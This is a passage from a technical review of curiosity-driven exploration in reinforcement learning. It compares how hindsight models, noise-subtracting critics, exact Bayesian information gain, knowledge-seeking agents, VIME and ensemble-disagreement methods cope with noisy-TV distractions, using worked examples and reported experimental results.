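where x is the state, a is the action, f is a fixed rule, and z contains all the luck involved in the step. Any random environment can be written this way, with z independent of the state and the action. For the television with a remote control, z could be a channel number that the environment draws at every step. The rule f shows that channel if the agent presses the remote and leaves the picture alone otherwise. The action decides whether the draw matters, but has no effect on the draw.

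The agent knows neither f nor z, so it trains three networks:

1. A generator looks at the state, the action and the outcome, and produces a list of 256 numbers to serve as z.
2. A reconstructor receives the state, the action and z, and tries to reproduce the outcome.
3. A critic tries to pick out the z that belongs to a given state and action from among the z's of other steps. The better it does, the larger the generator's penalty.

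The reward is r = w·‖x_{t+1} − x̂_{t+1}‖² + I, where x̂ is the reconstruction, I measures how much z reveals about the state and action, and w is a weight. In practice, the I term stayed close to zero, so nearly all of the reward was reconstruction error.

Without the penalty, the generator could copy the whole outcome into z, which would make the reconstruction perfect and eliminate the reward before the agent had explored anything. Jarrett and colleagues checked for such copying in Montezuma's Revenge by training extra networks to predict the outcome from different inputs. Using z alone gave the largest errors, the state and action gave smaller ones, and all three together gave the smallest. This suggests that z contained some information about the outcome but was far from a copy of it.

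They also prove that, with a suitable weight, the reward is at least as large as the KL divergence between the true probabilities and the model's. The reward falls to zero when the networks reach their best settings, provided they can represent the true rule and the true luck. The 2017 paper on surprise defined surprise as this same divergence, so even a perfect version of the method would pass the noise test but fail the forgetting test.

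Jarrett and colleagues added hindsight to BYOL-Explore, a prediction-error method that had beaten human scores on hard Atari games. In a small maze, they overlaid the agent's view with random pixels whenever it chose to do nothing. BYOL-Explore kept choosing to do nothing, while the version with hindsight explored as well as it did without the noise.

They then ran both on Montezuma's Revenge with the game set to repeat the agent's previous action at random, the same kind of randomness that had once kept an agent walking between two rooms. With no task reward, BYOL-Explore made almost no progress, while the version with hindsight found most of the rooms. Here z can record whether the game repeated an action, and a model given z can work out where the agent ended up. The repeats still made the game harder, and the hindsight agent found about 25% fewer rooms and scored about 75% less than it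 did without them. Without the repeats, it found about as many rooms as BYOL-Explore did. These results come from three runs each. In a wider test on the ten hardest Atari games for exploration, with only one run per game, hindsight improved the score in most games.

The Bank Heist results are harder to interpret. BYOL-Explore scored poorly there, and the version with hindsight scored far higher. Jarrett and colleagues argue that the score reflects exploration, because a car has to survive, rob banks and refuel to reach new cities. But the trapped agent in the 2021 experiments earned a high score by staying in the trap, so a count of the places visited would have been better evidence that hindsight helped the agent explore.

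### Subtracting the error that will remain

Bhaskara and Wang start from the goal of a model that, by the end of training, has small errors everywhere the agent has been. Ideally, they would reward each training update by how much it reduces the total error over all past observations, but computing this at every step would require running the model on the agent's whole history.

Rearranging the sum makes this unnecessary. Suppose the model's error on some observation is 5 when the agent first sees it, then falls to 4, 2 and finally 1, where it stays. The falls of 1, 2 and 1 add up to 4, which is the first error minus the last. If future rewards count as much as present ones, the agent can receive the whole amount at the time of the visit, so the reward becomes the current error minus the final error.

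The final error lies in the future, so a second network, the critic, estimates it. At each step the world model makes its prediction, trains on the observation, and is measured again on the same observation. The critic learns to predict this second error from the state and action. The reward is

r = e(s, a) − φ(s, a),

where e is the world model's error before the update and φ is the critic's estimate. Setting φ to zero gives back plain prediction error. Using the second error itself, in place of a learned estimate, gives a simple form of learning progress that rewards one-step improvement. That version depends on a single noisy sample, while the critic pools many visits and carries what it learns over to similar cells.

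Their experiment uses the grid on which RND did badly when it received the random patterns as input. The 30-by-30 grid has 450 learnable cells on the left and 450 random cells on the right. Neighboring learnable cells have shifted copies of the same pattern, so learning one helps with the next. The agent starts on the right, next to the boundary. It usually moves to the neighboring cell with the highest average past reward, but 30% of the time it moves at random. Each reward had five runs of 35,000 steps, all training the same kind of world model.

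| Reward | Final error on learnable cells | Time in the learnable half, last 5,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Error minus true noise (oracle) | 1.736 ± 0.063 | 95.3% |
| Error minus critic's estimate (network) | 1.858 ± 0.080 | 70.9% |
| Error minus critic's estimate (lookup table) | 1.912 ± 0.070 | 32.0% |
| RND on the agent's position | 2.220 ± 0.109 | 52.8% |
| None (random walk) | 2.348 ± 0.377 | 42.6% |
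| One-step improvement | 2.939 ± 0.398 | 32.2% |
| Visit counts | 5.588 ± 0.794 | 58.7% |
| RND on the observed pattern | 6.842 ± 0.212 | 1.3% |
| Prediction error | 7.114 ± 0.147 | about 0% |

The oracle is given the true noise level of every cell, so it shows how well the method could do with a perfect estimate. The learned critic came within about 7% of the oracle. It consistently beat the other rewards, as its worst run ended at 1.975 and the best random walk at 2.027. It was also faster, bringing the world model's error below 3 after 13,400 steps, compared with 21,700 for RND on position and 34,400 for one-step improvement.

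Four of the bonuses did worse than no bonus. Prediction error and RND on the observed pattern drew the agent into the random half and kept it there. One-step improvement varied so much that it often rewarded the agent for noise. The random walk also benefited from the open grid and from starting beside the learnable half. Bhaskara and Wang point out that it would do far worse in a maze where reaching the learnable region takes a long, deliberate route.

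The failure of visit counts is more puzzling. This reward is 1/√N for a cell visited N times, so it falls with every visit whether or not the agent can learn anything there. Bhaskara and Wang attribute the poor result to the time the agent spends in the random half, but something besides the share of time must matter. The agent rewarded for visit counts spent more of its late training in the learnable half than the random walk did, yet its final error was more than twice as large. The lookup-table critic reached 1.912 with just 32.0% of its time in the learnable half. Perhaps it also matters how evenly the agent spreads its visits over the 450 cells, or how long it stays away from each.

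The grid is also an easy place to estimate noise. All 450 random cells are equally noisy, so the critic only has to learn one noise level for half of the grid, and its estimate was within 5% after 400 steps. The error also hardly varies between visits, because predicting 0.5 for every pixel gives the same error whatever the pattern. Noise in a camera image, by contrast, can vary with the place, the action and the moment. Bhaskara and Wang have not yet tried the critic in a larger environment, and they did not compare it with AMA or hindsight.

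### When the estimate is too low or too high

Suppose the agent estimates the variance of the three-channel television at 4, when it is really 6. Each press then gives an average reward of 2, forever. A room with something to learn may give more than that at first, but its reward shrinks as the model improves. Once it drops below 2 per step, the agent does better by going back to the television. With a small underestimate, the agent therefore learns the big things in the room but leaves before learning the details.

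Early in training, the agent is likely to underestimate the noise. Hou and colleagues argue that AMA needs massive amounts of data before it can filter out noise reliably, and that until then noise dominates the agent's exploration. The hindsight method also underestimates the noise if z has too few dimensions to encode all of it, because the rest stays in the reconstruction error. Bhaskara and Wang note that their critic tends to correct underestimates. The extra reward brings the agent back to the noisy cell, each visit gives the critic another example, and the estimate rises until the reward disappears.

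An estimate that is too high has no such remedy. Box B always returns the same digit, which the agent does not know yet. If the agent wrongly believes Box B is a coin toss, it expects 1 bit of surprise from a press and subtracts 1 bit of noise. The reward is zero, so the agent has no reason to press the box and find out that it was wrong. It would press the box only through a random action or because of a reward for something else nearby. In the grid, the critic's estimates for the learnable cells rose for about the first 500 steps, because the world model was still making large errors there, and later fell as the model improved. The agent's frequent random moves probably helped, as they kept taking it back to cells it might otherwise have avoided.

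Noise estimates can also stay too high because the world model is too weak. If a small network can't learn a complicated but regular pattern, its error never falls, and the critic learns to treat that error as irreducible. Bhaskara and Wang regard this as an efficient use of limited capacity, since the agent moves on to things its model can learn. But if a designer later gives the agent a better model and keeps the old critic, the agent has no incentive to return to the pattern.

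Some designers deliberately subtract more than the noise. Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, define a reward equal to the expected surprise minus (1 + p) times the noise, where p is a penalty weight. With p = 0, this is information gain. With a positive p, the agent explores while it has something to learn, and afterwards prefers calm places to noisy ones. Each press of Box C would reduce its total reward by p bits.

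The penalty can also discourage learning. The coin from the drawer is either fair or two-headed, and tossing it gives 0.81 bits of expected surprise, of which 0.5 bits are noise. With p = 1 the reward is 0.81 − 1 = −0.19 bits, so an agent that could earn zero by doing nothing would not toss the coin, although it would learn something from a toss. The reward is positive only if p is below about 0.62. Furutanpey and Dustdar reduce a related problem in the version they run by not applying the penalty where the next few steps lead somewhere informative.

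Even a correct estimate can fail if the program then replaces negative rewards with zero. Mavor-Parker and colleagues do this in MiniGrid, and Bhaskara and Wang do it in their grid. For the three-channel television, the rewards of 3, −6 and 3 become 3, 0 and 3, which average 2 per press. The agent would get the same average from estimating the variance at 4. This may partly explain why AMA needed such a large η/λ in MiniGrid. The problem would not have shown up in Bhaskara and Wang's grid, where the error from a well-trained model is nearly the same at every visit.

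An agent that subtracts the noise can also forget its estimate of that noise. If its estimate of the television's variance fell from 6 to 0 while its forecast stayed perfect, each press would again give an average reward of 6 until the agent relearned the variance.

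## Does exact information gain ignore noise?

An agent that keeps an explicit set of hypotheses about its environment does not have to estimate noise from its errors, because each hypothesis assigns a probability to every outcome and so specifies how random the outcomes are. Information gain rewards the agent for learning which hypothesis is true. If the truth is among the hypotheses and the agent applies Bayes' rule exactly, it gets no reward for observing pure noise.

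### Splitting surprise into information and noise

Let w(h), the weight of hypothesis h, be the probability the agent gives to h, and p(x|h) the probability of outcome x if h is true. The agent's forecast is the weighted average, p(x) = Σ w(h)·p(x|h). When the agent sees x, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by p(x|h)/p(x). A hypothesis gains weight if it gave x a higher probability than the forecast did.

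Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, considered experiments whose purpose is to gain knowledge about the world, not to reach a decision. Lindley's measure, which statisticians now call expected information gain, is the entropy of the beliefs before the observation minus their average entropy afterwards:

expected information gain = H(w) − Σ p(x)·H(w|x).

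This is the mutual information between the hypothesis and the observation, so it also equals the expected surprise minus the noise:

expected information gain = H(X) − Σ w(h)·H(X|h).

The table shows the split for a single press of each box, and for a version of Box C in which the agent does not know the coin's bias.

| Source | Expected surprise | Information | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box A | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
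| Box B, first press | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Box B, later presses | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Box C | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Box C with unknown bias, first press | 1 bit | 0.28 bits | 0.72 bits |

Subtracting the noise does not always change which option an agent should choose. *Optimal experimental design* (2024), a review of the field, describes measurements of an unknown signal plus random error, where the error has the same distribution whatever the experimenter measures. The noise term is then the same for every option, so the option with the highest expected surprise is also the most informative. An agent that seeks surprise can choose a less informative option when some options are noisier than others, as Box C is noisier than Box B.

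In 1979, the statistician José-Miguel Bernardo derived Lindley's measure from a theory of what an experimenter should want, as *A model-based adaptive sampling framework for infectious disease surveillance* (2026) recounts. Lindley had not done this himself. In Bernardo's argument, people are scored on the probabilities they report for a set of hypotheses. An honest report should earn the best expected score, and the score should depend only on the probability given to the hypothesis that turns out to be true. Under mild smoothness conditions, only a logarithmic score meets both requirements. Expected information gain is the average rise in that score, so it rewards an agent for giving more probability to the truth.

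### A box with an unknown bias

If the agent knows only that Box C tosses a coin, and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely, it can learn about the bias by pressing. Its forecast for the first press is 1/2, so its expected surprise is 1 bit. If it knew the bias, its expected surprise would average 0.72 bits, because many of the possible coins are lopsided. The expected information gain from the first press is the difference, 0.28 bits. If the first press returns a 1, the forecast for another 1 rises to 2/3, and the expected gain from the second press is 0.20 bits.

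After a large number n of presses, the next one gives about 1/(2n) nats of information on average, where a nat is 1.44 bits. To see why, let p be the forecast and d its error. For small d, the divergence between the true coin and the forecast is about d²/(2p(1 − p)) nats. After n presses, d² averages about p(1 − p)/n, so the divergence averages about 1/(2n) nats.

The next press is therefore worth about 0.007 bits after 100 presses and less than a millionth of a bit after a million. Its value never reaches zero, because one more toss always adds a little information about the bias. The total grows without limit, but very slowly. On average, it reaches about 2.7 bits after 100 presses and 9.4 bits after a million, while surprise would total roughly 720,000 bits over the same million. An agent rewarded for information gain will soon leave this box for anywhere with more to learn, though it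 may return once everything else is worth even less.

### A limit on the total reward

If an agent has finitely many hypotheses and never forgets, its total reward from information gain can't exceed the initial entropy of its beliefs. The reward at each step is the entropy before the observation minus the entropy after it, so the intermediate entropies cancel when the rewards are added up. The total is therefore the initial entropy minus the final entropy, and the final entropy can't be negative.

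In the world of the three boxes, the only unknown is Box B's digit, so the agent can earn only 1 bit in total. An agent with 1,024 equally likely hypotheses can earn at most 10 bits, however long it lives and however noisy its world is. The coin with an unknown bias has no such limit because the bias can take infinitely many values. If the agent considered only whole percentages from 0 to 100, the total could not exceed 6.66 bits. These limits assume perfect memory, since an agent that erased what it had learned could earn the same bits again.

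A program can also use the KL divergence of the new beliefs from the old ones as its reward. This has the same average as the reduction in entropy, but the two can differ a great deal on a single observation. Suppose an agent is 90% sure that a coin lands heads nine times in ten, and gives a 10% chance to its landing heads one time in ten. If the coin lands tails, the agent will consider the two possibilities equally likely. The entropy of its beliefs will rise from 0.47 bits to 1 bit, so the entropy-based reward will be −0.53 bits, while the KL divergence will be +0.74 bits.

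Neither version measures whether a change of belief was in the right direction. If the coin from the drawer is fair but lands heads five times in a row, the agent becomes 97% sure that it has two heads. Both versions give the agent 0.80 bits for those five tosses taken together, although it has moved away from the truth. If the sixth toss is a tail, the agent learns that the coin is fair. The drop in entropy gives 0.20 bits for that toss, so the total equals the initial 1 bit of uncertainty. The KL divergence gives 5.04 bits, for a total of about 5.8. The ceiling therefore holds in every history for the drop in entropy, but only on average for the KL divergence. *Bayesian Effective Dimension from Information Growth* (2025) makes the general point that mutual information is a property of the whole experiment, averaged over the prior, and not of any one resulting belief.

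### Television snow

Itti and Baldi's *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention* uses "surprise" for the KL divergence of the new beliefs from the old ones. Other researchers usually call it "Bayesian surprise" to distinguish it from the Shannon surprise, −log₂ p(x), used so far. An outcome can be very improbable under every hypothesis and still provide almost no evidence about which one is true, in which case its Shannon surprise is high but its Bayesian surprise is low.

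Television snow is the standard example. On a screen of 200 black or white pixels, each frame of snow carries 200 bits of Shannon surprise for a viewer who expects snow, which is the highest average any source of such pictures can have. Suppose a viewer turns on the television believing that the chance of snow is one in a thousand and that an ordinary program would almost never produce such a picture. The first frame makes the viewer almost certain that the screen is showing snow, a Bayesian surprise of about 10 bits. Each later frame still carries 200 bits of Shannon surprise, but the viewer's beliefs barely change, so the Bayesian surprise is close to zero. *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* calls this contrast the "snow-screen paradox".

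Itti and Baldi also tested whether Bayesian surprise predicts where people look. They recorded the eye movements of eight people watching clips of street scenes, television and video games, and computed surprise from simple features such as color and motion. About 72% of gaze shifts went to places more surprising than average. Surprise predicted gaze nearly 20% better than the next-best measure and 60% better than the entropy of small image patches. These results do not directly compare the two kinds of surprise, because patch entropy measures the variety within an image, not what the viewer expected to see.

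### Three knowledge-seeking agents

Most of the theory of information-seeking agents grew out of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealized agent. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it exactly. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau (2011) objected that AIXI depends on a "teacher" to define its rewards, and proposed an agent whose only goal is to explore its world.

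Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, compare three agents of this type: Square, Shannon and KL-KSA (KSA stands for "knowledge-seeking agent"). They attribute the first two to Orseau's 2011 work. KL-KSA comes from later work by Orseau and others. The table gives each agent's reward for an observation x and the result at each box.

| Agent | Reward | Box A | Box B, first press | Box B, later | Box C |
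|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | −p(x) | −1 | −1/2 | −1 | −1/2 |
| Shannon | −log₂ p(x) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| KL-KSA | H(w) − H(w given x) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Square and Shannon both seek observations to which they assign low probability. This works in a deterministic world, where each hypothesis gives every observation a probability of 0 or 1. An uncertain forecast can then only mean that the agent doesn't know which hypothesis is true. The noise term is zero, so Shannon's expected reward equals expected information gain. Square's expected reward is highest when hypotheses drawn at random from the agent's beliefs are most likely to disagree about the next observation.

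When the hypotheses allow for randomness, a forecast can be uncertain even if the agent knows the truth, as at Box C. In an interview (Muehlhauser 2013, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*), Orseau acknowledged that the 2011 agent works only in deterministic environments and that in other environments "it may stare at a detuned TV screen forever".

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, designed KL-KSA to fix this. It works with any countable set of hypotheses, including the set of all computable environments with randomness. They show that it does not treat noise as information, and that it learns to predict even the consequences of actions it does not take. The second result is strong because an agent that learns only from what it does can remain wrong about everything else. The agent may still be left with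 more than one hypothesis. In the master's thesis *AIXIJS*, Aslanides (2016) gives the example of the hypothesis that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday, which no observation before then can rule out.

Orseau and colleagues also show that KL-KSA avoids inescapable traps. An agent rewarded only for correct predictions might jump into a pit where every observation is the same, since it would never be wrong again. KL-KSA has no incentive to jump, because it would have nothing more to learn there.

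Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, report that both the Shannon agent and KL-KSA eventually do as well as the best possible policy for their own reward in deterministic computable environments. Aslanides states the KL-KSA result more broadly, for environments of any kind. The narrower version is safer to rely on, and the results about noise and prediction do not depend on which version is correct.

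Leike and Hutter also give an example in which the entropy formula leads an agent to choose the wrong action even though no observation is random. In their framework the environment may end at any step, so the probabilities of the possible observations can add up to less than 1. The example has two equally likely worlds and two actions. The first action returns a 0 in one world and a 1 in the other, so it would identify the world, but there is a 90% chance that the environment ends instead. The second returns a 0 in both worlds, but there is a 50% chance that the environment ends instead. The entropy formula gives 0.43 for the first action and 0.5 for the second, so the agent chooses the second, from which it can learn nothing. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 gives 1 bit for the first action and 0 bits for the second, so the agent chooses the first.

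Because information gain fades, an agent can also use it to decide when to stop exploring. BayesExp, an agent designed by Tor Lattimore, explores whenever its expected information gain exceeds a threshold that gradually falls to zero, and otherwise pursues the task. Leike and Hutter describe a proof that the share of time spent exploring also shrinks to zero, as does the average shortfall in task reward. The same rule would fail next to Box C if it used surprise instead of information gain, because the expected surprise there never falls below 1 bit.

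### What happened in the gridworld

Aslanides and colleagues ran the three agents in a maze on a 10-by-10 grid. An agent can move in four directions or stay where it is, and it sees only which of the neighboring tiles are walls. One tile is a dispenser, which looks like any other tile but gives 100 points with probability 0.75 at each step the agent spends on it. The knowledge-seeking agents aren't rewarded for points, but they observe them, so the dispenser is a source of noise.

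Each agent used one of two sets of hypotheses, the location model or the tile-by-tile model. With the location model, the agent knew the maze and the odds of a payout but not where the dispenser was, so it started with 100 equally likely hypotheses, one per tile, and an entropy of 6.64 bits. With the tile-by-tile model, the agent was uncertain about what each tile contained and held separate beliefs about each one, so finding one dispenser did not rule out others. Aslanides reports the mean and standard deviation, over 50 runs, of the share of reachable tiles each agent had visited after 200 steps.

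| Agent | Location model | Tile-by-tile model |
|---|---|---|
| KL-KSA | 77.2% ± 20.6 | 98.8% ± 0.9 |
| Square | 66.2% ± 27.4 | 86.9% ± 7.8 |
| Shannon | 65.9% ± 29.6 | 72.7% ± 10.0 |

With the location model, an agent that finds the dispenser has resolved everything its hypotheses left uncertain, and only the next payout remains unpredictable. Square and Shannon stayed at the dispenser. KL-KSA had no information left to gain, so all its actions were equally good and it wandered at random. Its lead of 11 percentage points comes partly from that wandering rather than from purposeful exploration. The large spread is mainly due to luck, because an agent that found the dispenser early stopped exploring early.

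The tile-by-tile model gives a better test, because the agent still has much to learn after it finds the dispenser. KL-KSA continued past the dispenser and had visited more than 90% of the maze after 100 steps. Square also explored most of the maze, probably because unvisited tiles were unpredictable too. Shannon did worse than Square, but this had little to do with noise. The planning program needs to know the largest possible reward, but −log₂ p(x) has no upper limit, so the programmers had to pick one. Aslanides explains that a poor choice can make the agent keep waiting on an empty tile, because the less likely it considers a payout there, the larger its reward for seeing one. The gap between KL-KSA and Square is therefore better evidence about noise than the gap between KL-KSA and Shannon.

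In a separate experiment, Aslanides put a tile that produced random observations next to the starting position. The tile could produce so many different observations that each was less probable than anything the agent could expect to find by exploring. Square and Shannon watched the tile instead of exploring, while KL-KSA explored normally.

It remains unexplained why Square and Shannon collected more points than an agent that was trying to collect points. The dispenser was the only source of both noise and points, so agents drawn to noise also earned points, but Aslanides expected the point-seeking agent to do at least as well. Aslanides considered a bug in the planner but thought it implausible. A bug is less of a concern for the comparison among the three knowledge-seeking agents, because those results match what the formulas predict. Exact information gain was practical to compute in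 this maze because the location model has only 100 hypotheses. The planner has to recompute the agent's uncertainty at every step it simulates, so the running time grows with the square of the number of hypotheses.

### What the agent considers possible

Two agents can make identical forecasts and still receive different amounts of information gain. Suppose one agent knows that Box C tosses a fair coin, while another believes that the digits come from a list fixed in advance and considers every list equally likely. Both forecast a 1 with probability 1/2 at every press. The first agent gets no reward, but the second gets 1 bit per press because each digit rules out half of the remaining lists. After 20 presses the second agent has received 20 bits, although it is no better at predicting the next digit than when it began. The ceiling still holds because there are about a million possible lists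 of 20 digits, which gives an initial entropy of 20 bits.

A set of hypotheses can also be too narrow. Suppose a box alternates between 0 and 1, but the agent considers only coins with a fixed bias. The agent will settle on a bias of 1/2, its expected information gain will fade as it did for the real coin, and it will leave without noticing a pattern it could have found with a slightly richer set of hypotheses.

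Whether information gain brings an agent closer to the truth also depends on those hypotheses. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) expresses expected information gain as an average over the experimenter's own joint distribution of unknowns and measurements, and considers what to do when that distribution is wrong. An experiment designed around a wrong model can leave the experimenter worse informed, so *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification* (2023) proposes an additional measure of the information gained or lost relative to the true model.

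Even with exact Bayesian updating, noise can keep producing reward if none of the agent's hypotheses is true. Suppose Box C's coin is fair, but the agent considers only two possibilities, that it returns a 1 either 60% or 40% of the time. Each 1 multiplies the odds in favor of the first hypothesis by 1.5, and each 0 divides them by 1.5. The odds therefore drift at random, and the agent keeps moving between near-certainty in one hypothesis and near-certainty in the other. It expects to earn at most 1 bit in total. But if its reward is the KL divergence of the new beliefs from the old, the average total passes 20 bits within 10,000 presses and keeps growing, roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of presses. If its reward is the drop in entropy, the total can never exceed 1 bit, because the agent loses reward whenever it becomes less certain.

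## Does information gain still ignore noise when neural networks approximate it?

The maze in the gridworld experiments needed only 100 hypotheses. For a neural network, every setting of the weights is a hypothesis. If a small network had 1,000 weights and each could take ten values, there would be 10^1000 settings, and applying Bayes' rule would require averaging over all of them at every observation. Real weights are continuous, so the average becomes an integral, which in general cannot be solved exactly for networks that can model a complicated environment. Programs therefore compute the reward from a much simpler belief. Whether the agent still ignores noise depends on how the belief is simplified.

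### A bell curve for every weight

*VIME* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016) gives each weight of the world model its own bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and treats the weights as independent. After each observation, the program computes how one training step on that observation would move the curves. The reward is the KL divergence of the moved curves from the old ones. The program makes its lasting updates later, by training on random batches of past experience.

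Noise can still produce reward, depending on how σ changes. Suppose a model has one weight, which directly predicts a number, and the number varies randomly with variance v around an average that the agent has already learned. Each random outcome still shifts the weight slightly, and the average reward from that shift is roughly proportional to σ²/v. Under Bayes' rule, σ² would fall to about v/n after n observations, so the reward would fall as 1/n, as exact information gain does for a coin with an unknown bias. If the approximation stops σ from shrinking, the agent keeps receiving reward for noise.

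Houthooft and colleagues also divide each reward by a typical recent value, based on the median KL divergence of earlier trajectories. If most steps give 0.0001 nats and a television gives 0.001, the television's reward becomes 10. It would also be 10 if both values were a hundred times larger, so the agent may still have an incentive to watch even when it has almost nothing left to learn.

The original VIME experiments tested sparse rewards, not noisy TVs. VIME reached the goal in most runs on three such tasks, while random movements almost never did and a reward for prediction error did poorly. *Noisy Natural Gradient as Variational Inference* (2017) replaced VIME's independent bell curves with a richer approximation and kept the policy learning the same. Exploration improved considerably on all three of the paper's tasks, so the quality of the approximate belief matters even without a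 noisy TV.

### Disagreement among several predictors

Another approach trains a few networks, called an ensemble, and treats them as the only hypotheses. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, used five predictors. Each started from different random weights and trained on its own random resample of the agent's experience. The reward is the variance of their predictions,

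r = average over k of ‖f_k(s, a) − f̄(s, a)‖²,

where f_k is the prediction of network k and f̄ is the mean prediction. The next observation does not appear in the formula, so a surprising outcome affects the reward only by changing the predictors in later training.

Box C shows how noise affects the reward at first. Suppose five predictors each see four separate tosses of a fair coin and predict the average of their own tosses. If they see 1, 2, 3, 1 and 3 ones, they predict 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.25 and 0.75. Their disagreement, measured as the variance of these predictions, is 0.0625 (dividing by four instead of five to correct for the small sample). The agent earns a reward at the coin because its predictors happened to see different results. After n tosses each, the disagreement averages 0.25/n, while the squared error of a single predictor averages 0.25 + 0.25/n.

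| Tosses seen by each predictor | Disagreement | Squared prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.3125 |
| 25 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.0025 | 0.2525 |
| 10,000 | 0.000025 | 0.250025 |

Dividing the disagreement by twice the coin's variance gives 1/(2n) nats, which matches the exact information gain for a coin with an unknown bias. But the reward omits that division. At the three-channel television, where the variance is 6, the disagreement is 6/n. The reward is therefore 24 times as large for the television as for the coin, although the agent learns about as much from a press in either case.

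*Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) derives disagreement from information gain by assuming that noise has constant variance. Information gain is the expected surprise minus the noise, but every forecast is given the same fixed variance, so the noise term does not affect the choice of action. The remaining term is largest where the predictors' means are far apart, so the paper uses the variance of those means as a stand-in. *MaxInfoRL* (2024) also assumes constant noise variance, and rewards the agent for an upper bound on information gain.

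Sekar and colleagues' agent, Plan2Explore, trains its policy on futures simulated by its world model. It can therefore head for places where its five predictors will probably disagree, without first finding them by chance. Sekar and colleagues tested it on 20 control tasks with camera images, but not on a noisy TV. For noise, they relied on the argument that all the predictors eventually settle on the average outcome.

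Pathak and colleagues had tested that argument in three settings. In an earlier version of the handwritten-digit task from the AMA experiments, disagreement fell almost to zero for both the regular and the random pairs, while prediction error stayed higher for the random ones. In a maze with a television and a remote control, the agent rewarded for disagreement learned to reach the goal faster than one rewarded for prediction error, although the two did about equally well without the television. The agent rewarded for disagreement also did better in Atari games that randomly repeated the previous action. Pathak and colleagues report these results as learning curves, without final scores. In a small simulation by Mavor-Parker and colleagues, an ensemble's variance likewise fell both in a region with a regular pattern and in a region of pure noise.

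Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez (2018) kept the noise term in *Model-Based Active Exploration*. In their method, MAX, each predictor outputs a full probability distribution, and the reward is the entropy of the average forecast minus the average entropy of the separate forecasts. For the five coin predictors, these entropies are 1 bit and 0.85 bits, so the reward is 0.15 bits. MAX also gives a reward for a fair coin until its predictors agree.

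For continuous observations, Shyam and colleagues use a measure of entropy that is easier to compute, and they move each predicted variance 90% of the way toward a common upper limit. If the limit is 1, variances of 0.01 and 0.9 become 0.901 and 0.99. This version therefore comes close to assuming equal noise everywhere, as Plan2Explore does.

Their clearest noise test used a chain of 50 states with a random trap at one end. The trap slowed MAX down, but the agent still explored the chain. But MAX needs a fairly large ensemble to work well. *An Adversarial Objective for Scalable Exploration* (2020) ran it with 32 predictors and found that a rival method significantly outperformed it as the ensemble got smaller.

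### Information about a hidden variable

*Curiosity-Driven Exploration via Latent Bayesian Surprise* (Mazzaglia, Catal et al., 2022) avoids both VIME's weight updates and the need to train several predictors. Its world model describes each outcome with a hidden variable z. One network predicts z from the state and action, a second infers z from the state, action and outcome, and a third reconstructs the outcome from z. The reward is the KL divergence of the inferred distribution from the predicted one.

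This reward measures information about z, which describes one outcome, whereas VIME measures information about the rules that produce all outcomes. If z encodes which channel a television landed on, every press gives new information about z, and the reward never fades. Training counteracts this by adding a penalty of β times the same KL divergence, so z should encode only details that improve the reconstruction enough to outweigh the penalty.

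Whether the model records noise depends on the noise's scale. Suppose the reconstruction loss is half the squared error, β is 1, and the noise is Gaussian with variance v. A fully trained model leaves the noise out of z if v is below 1. If v is above 1, the model records part of the noise, and the agent earns ½ ln v nats at every step. With v = 6, that is 0.9 nats. Under these assumptions, multiplying the observations by a constant could turn noise that earns nothing into a permanent reward.

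Mazzaglia and colleagues used a similar task with digits and measured the ratio of the reward for random transitions to the reward for regular ones. The ratio ended close to 1 for their method and for disagreement, while random transitions stayed more rewarding for ICM and RND. A ratio of 1 means random transitions earn no more reward than regular ones, but both rewards could still be well above zero.

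Their other test added a random number between −1 and 1 to the observations of a simulated car in a valley. The agent could redraw the number at any time. While it did so, the car froze in one version and coasted without power in the other. The table shows the percentage of 100 position-and-speed bins that each agent visited, averaged over eight runs.

| Reward | No noise | Noise, car freezes | Noise, car coasts |
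|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Bayesian surprise | 91.75 | 82.38 | 87.0 |
| Disagreement | 90.88 | 68.75 | 77.38 |
| VIME | 89.57 | 69.38 | 84.12 |
| RND | 67.38 | 30.75 | 28.38 |
| ICM | 91.75 | 28.75 | 17.25 |
| None (random actions) | 15.0 | 11.5 | 12.62 |

Disagreement and VIME each lost about a quarter of their coverage when the car froze. The random agent, which does not seek out noise, lost a similar proportion from a much lower starting point. Steps wasted while the car was frozen may therefore explain much of the loss. The test is also easy because the television is a single number with a variance of 1/3, below the threshold of 1 in the calculation above. The latent method might do worse with larger noise.

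### Conditional Information Gain

In May 2026, Joseph, Fechner and colleagues ran a broader test in *CIG*, which also introduced a new reward, Conditional Information Gain. Like Plan2Explore, their agent plans in imagination, 15 steps at a time. Plan2Explore scores each imagined step separately, so a plan that passes the same puzzling junction five times earns the full reward five times. Exact information gain would reward the repeats less, because it counts only what each observation adds to the earlier ones.

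The CIG reward for step t is

r_t = log(K_t + N − R_t),

where K_t is the disagreement among five predictors, N is an estimate of the noise, and R_t is the part of the disagreement that earlier steps of the same plan already account for. R_t is large when the predictors differ from their mean in the same pattern as before. For example, let the disagreement be 1 and N be 0.1. The first visit to the junction earns log 1.1, or 0.10. On an exact repeat, R_t is 0.91 and the reward drops to −1.66. A step where the predictors disagree in an unrelated pattern earns 0.10 again, and one where they agree completely earns log 0.1, or −2.30.

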